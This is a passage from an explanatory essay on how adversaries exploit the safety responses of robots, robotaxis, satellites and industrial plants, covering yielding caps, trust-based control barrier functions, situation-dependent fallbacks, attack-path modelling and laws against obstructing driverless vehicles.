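If the robot waits for exactly as long as the detour would take, then takes the detour, it never loses more than twice the minimum time, even if the person knows the rule. Suppose the detour takes 3 minutes. If the person leaves within that time, the robot loses no more than it would have with perfect foresight. If they stay longer, it loses 6 minutes instead of 3.

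A shorter cap reduces the largest possible loss but also shortens the time an opponent must spend on each blockade. With the three-minute cap, an opponent has to block the robot for three minutes to make it lose six, while with the one-minute cap, blocking it for one minute makes it lose four. A cap also works only if the robot has another route, and the reach-avoid calculations described earlier could show in advance whether one exists.

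The system also has to tell one party from another. At a busy crossing, each pedestrian may delay a car by only a few seconds, so nobody reaches a personal cap even though the car never moves. A satellite operator with 50 m/s of fuel in reserve might use up to 5 m/s to avoid any one country's satellites, enough for ten dodges at 0.5 m/s each. But an opponent with ten satellites that had no visible connection could still exhaust the reserve.

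A cap on the total avoids this problem, but the opponent can try to push the system to the cap. The inspection craft, for example, stop work and park when their fuel allowance is nearly used up.

Taking another route is safe only if the system understands why its way is blocked. The Waymo that met a police blockade on a freeway in November 2026 edged towards a gap near the patrol cars until officers closed it, Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. A car with a time limit on giving way could easily make the same mistake, though nothing suggests that such a limit prompted this attempt.

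No one appears to have published a trial of a cap on yielding. Operators could probably test one without much risk in a warehouse, where they know the layout and can record delays and near misses.

### Caution that depends on conduct

A cap on giving way applies equally to hostile and absent-minded people. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) proposes adjusting a robot's caution to how each neighbour behaves. The robot's safety filter has a setting, α, for how fast the robot may approach the edge of its safe region. The robot keeps a separate α for each neighbour, raising it for those it trusts and lowering it for the others.

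The trust score combines two measures, each between 0 and 1. The margin m shows how comfortably the robot could keep its safety constraint given the neighbour's movement. The courtesy measure c compares the neighbour's direction with the direct path to its goal, and is high if it appears to be going out of its way to be safe. If m₀ is the smallest margin the designers want, the score is

(m − m₀)c when m ≥ m₀, or

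(m − m₀)(1 − c) when m < m₀.

Suppose m₀ = 0.5. A neighbour that leaves plenty of room (m = 0.8) and turns aside (c = 0.9) scores 0.27, so α rises. A neighbour that comes straight at the robot (m = 0.2, c = 0.3) scores −0.21, so α falls.

In the team's simulation, three robots crossed an area with two others that ignored everyone and a hostile one that chased one of the three. With trust scores, all three reached their goals and stayed close to their planned paths. With α fixed at 0.8, they strayed from those paths and failed to arrive. This is weak evidence for trust, since the team describes 0.8 as very conservative, and a better fixed value might have worked too. (The paper gives m₀ as 1, which would rule out positive scores, yet its plots show some.)

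#### Opponents who feign good faith

The hostile robot in the simulation never pretended to be friendly, though even its score was positive at first. A cleverer opponent could behave well until the other robot let it come close. Changing α does not move the edge of the safe region, so in theory this should not matter. But the proof assumes that the robot can move as fast as the filter requires, and a real robot may not be able to.

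Suppose a stationary robot can accelerate away at 3 m/s², and a person nearby suddenly runs at it at 2 m/s. The gap shrinks by 0.67 m before the robot matches their speed. If the person was allowed within 2.3 m because the robot's trust level was high, they end up 1.63 m away, inside the two-metre limit. Designers can prevent this by keeping the minimum gap at 2.67 m at every trust level, so that higher trust reduces only the margin beyond what a worst-case opponent requires.

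The robot cannot always reduce its trust quickly. In the worked example, at a gap of 2.21 m, the robot must retreat at 0.6 m/s if α is 2 and at 0.8 m/s if α is 1. If its top speed is 0.7 m/s, suddenly lowering α from 2 to 1 leaves the filter without a solution. Parwana and colleagues therefore derive a limit on how fast α may fall.

#### Distrust and innocent people

When the robot distrusts someone, it lowers α and backs away sooner, so an opponent who wants to herd it does better by acting dangerously. The method was built to prevent collisions, and it does not discourage this abuse. A system could discourage it by responding to bad conduct with an earlier call to a human instead of giving way more.

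Innocent people may also look hostile. Parwana and colleagues note that a cooperative robot can seem uncooperative if a hostile one is interfering with it. Similarly, an opponent could make a robot distrust a bystander by pushing the bystander towards it.

Hostile people are also rare, so even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose one in 1,000 people who approach a robot is hostile, and its software flags 90% of hostile people and 2% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, it flags nine who are hostile and about 200 who are not. These mistakes matter little if the robot only keeps a bit farther away from the people it flags, but they would be unacceptable if it refused to serve them or called the police.

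### Fallbacks that fit the place and the threat

Stopping is often the safest choice for the vehicle, but it can endanger other people. In Dallas, a driverless car delayed firefighters for more than three minutes during a fatal emergency, as Bensley reports in *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*. Texas is now introducing licences and emergency response plans for robotaxi fleets.

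Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, would call this a contextual defeater, meaning that a safety argument fails because the surroundings differ from those assumed. The argument that a stationary car is safe may hold in a car park but not outside a fire station. A system could therefore choose its fallback based on its location and what has gone wrong. The table gives some possibilities.

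| Situation | Usual fallback | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fails in a junction | Stop | Clear the junction first, if a safe path exists |
| Attackers surround a robotaxi with passengers | Stay put | Stay locked, alert the police and leave as soon as a gap opens |
| Drone detects a false position | Hover or land | Fly away from the source using its camera, if it has one |
| Ship loses its connection in a busy channel | Stop | Continue slowly to a waiting area agreed in advance |

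Every alternative to stopping has to satisfy the same safety constraints, so engineers have more behaviour to check. The opponent can also exploit the rule for choosing between them. For instance, if a drone flies away from the apparent source of false signals, someone with a transmitter may be able to steer it. No one appears to have published a test of whether varied fallbacks make a system harder to exploit.

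### Safety responses as steps in an attack

In factories, a safety response can open a new route for an attacker. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that includes this possibility. The model combines three standard tools: an attack graph, which lists what an intruder can do in a computer network; a fault tree, which traces how one physical failure leads to another; and an event tree, which lists the safety steps that follow a fault. A planning program then searches all three together for a path to disaster.

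The team applied it to a simulated version of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, a common benchmark in process engineering. The attacker starts with access to the office network and wants to rupture the reactor. Using only the attack graph and the fault tree, as earlier models did, the program found a way to cause a pressure fault but not a rupture.

Once the team added the safety procedures, the program found a path to a reactor rupture. After the pressure fault, an alarm sounds and an operator recognises the problem. The procedure then calls for the operator to check the plant's control software from an engineering computer that is normally disconnected. Connecting the computer exposes it to the network, so the attacker can take it over and change the pressure settings. Further failures follow until the reactor ruptures. The team reproduced the steps on a test bench of virtual machines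 connected to a plant simulator.

The operator does nothing wrong in this scenario, and the attack depends on them following the procedure. Skipping the check would remove the attack path but could leave a real fault undetected, so the team instead recommends keeping the engineering computer isolated while the operator uses it. A validation program confirmed that the original attack plan then fails, but this does not show that every other plan would fail.

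The model covers 32 faults and about 190 safety steps, and the program solved it in 0.8 seconds. The model shows only whether a path exists, not how likely anyone is to follow it, and it can include only weaknesses its builders already know about. It also assumes each safety step has a fixed outcome once the operator has decided whether to carry it out.

Vehicle designers could use the same approach to examine what each fallback makes possible. A robotaxi that stops keeps its passengers within reach of an attacker, and a drone that lands can be stolen. An airline pilot who turns off collision warnings after repeated false alerts is no longer protected against real traffic. A model that ends with "the car stops safely" or "the pilot silences the alert" would leave out these risks.

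### Laws on blocking driverless vehicles

Operators can also try to discourage abuse with evidence and penalties. Many of these machines carry cameras, so they often record whoever interferes with them, but a recording deters people only if they expect someone to act on it.

Recent American rules on robotaxis mostly penalise the operator. KJZZ's *California will be able to cite autonomous vehicles for traffic violations* (2026) reports that California officials have been able to cite driverless cars for traffic violations since 1 July 2026, and that companies must give first responders a way to reach a human. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the state will also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

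Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, notes that in August 2026 companies did not have to send anyone to a car causing an obstruction. Senate Bill 1246 would set standards for remote staff and local technicians. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis of the March version, describes civil rather than criminal penalties for companies that break these rules. The bill later passed the legislature and went to the governor, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

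These rules give companies a good reason to get stopped cars moving, but they do not punish people who stop the cars on purpose. Unless the rules make an exception for deliberate obstruction, someone who traps a robotaxi near a fire could get the company fined.

Britain has gone further in punishing outsiders. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* amends the existing offence of tampering with vehicles. It also creates an offence of unlawfully endangering road users and so causing an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. However, the official online text marks Part 1 of the Act, which sets up the authorisation scheme for such vehicles, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The new offence does not cover someone who stands in front of a car without hurting anyone.

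General traffic laws may cover that case. Texas, for example, made it a felony in 2021 to knowingly block an emergency vehicle on its way to an emergency, though that law does not protect robotaxis. Land Line's *Texas highway protest law in effect Sept. 1* (2021) gives the penalty as six months to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

There appears to be no public evidence on whether any of these laws has reduced deliberate obstruction of driverless vehicles. Companies do not publish how often it happens, so researchers have no baseline. The chance of punishment probably matters at least as much as the maximum penalty. If one offender in 100 pays a $500 fine, the average cost is $5 per offender. Each of the 50 people in the Waymo prank paid a no-show fee of the same amount, which was evidently too little to deter them.

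### Opponents who can and cannot be punished

A safety rule may become easier to exploit when people know about it, but a penalty deters only people who know about it. Korzhyk and colleagues give an abstract example of how a public commitment can help. A player who commits publicly to choosing between two actions at random earns 2.5 on average, because the commitment changes what the other player does. If both players choose at the same time, the first earns only 1.

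For this to work in practice, someone has to be able to identify the opponent and carry out the penalty.

| Opponent | Who can identify them | Who can punish them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who makes bookings to cause delay | The operator, from their account | The operator, immediately |
| Person who blocks a robotaxi | Police, with the car's recordings | A court, if police and prosecutors pursue the case |
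| Private boat that harasses a ship | The ship's master or the coastguard | A court, though the case may cross borders |
| Foreign military satellite | Governments and tracking companies | Other governments, mainly through diplomacy or retaliation |
| Sender of false signals | Investigators, if they find the transmitter | A court, if it has jurisdiction over the sender |

Penalties are most promising against customers, because the operator knows who they are and can charge them or close their accounts without going to court. The operator still has to distinguish abuse from ordinary use. The visitor who asks the hospital robot for water, for example, may not know that the errand could cause a collision.

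Identifying an opponent is not enough when nobody has the power to punish them. Tracking companies can name the country whose satellite came too close, but publicity may be part of what that country wanted. Many countries could prosecute someone who sends false signals, but they would first have to find the transmitter, which may be switched off by then. Against both kinds of opponent, operators have to rely mainly on the design of the system itself.
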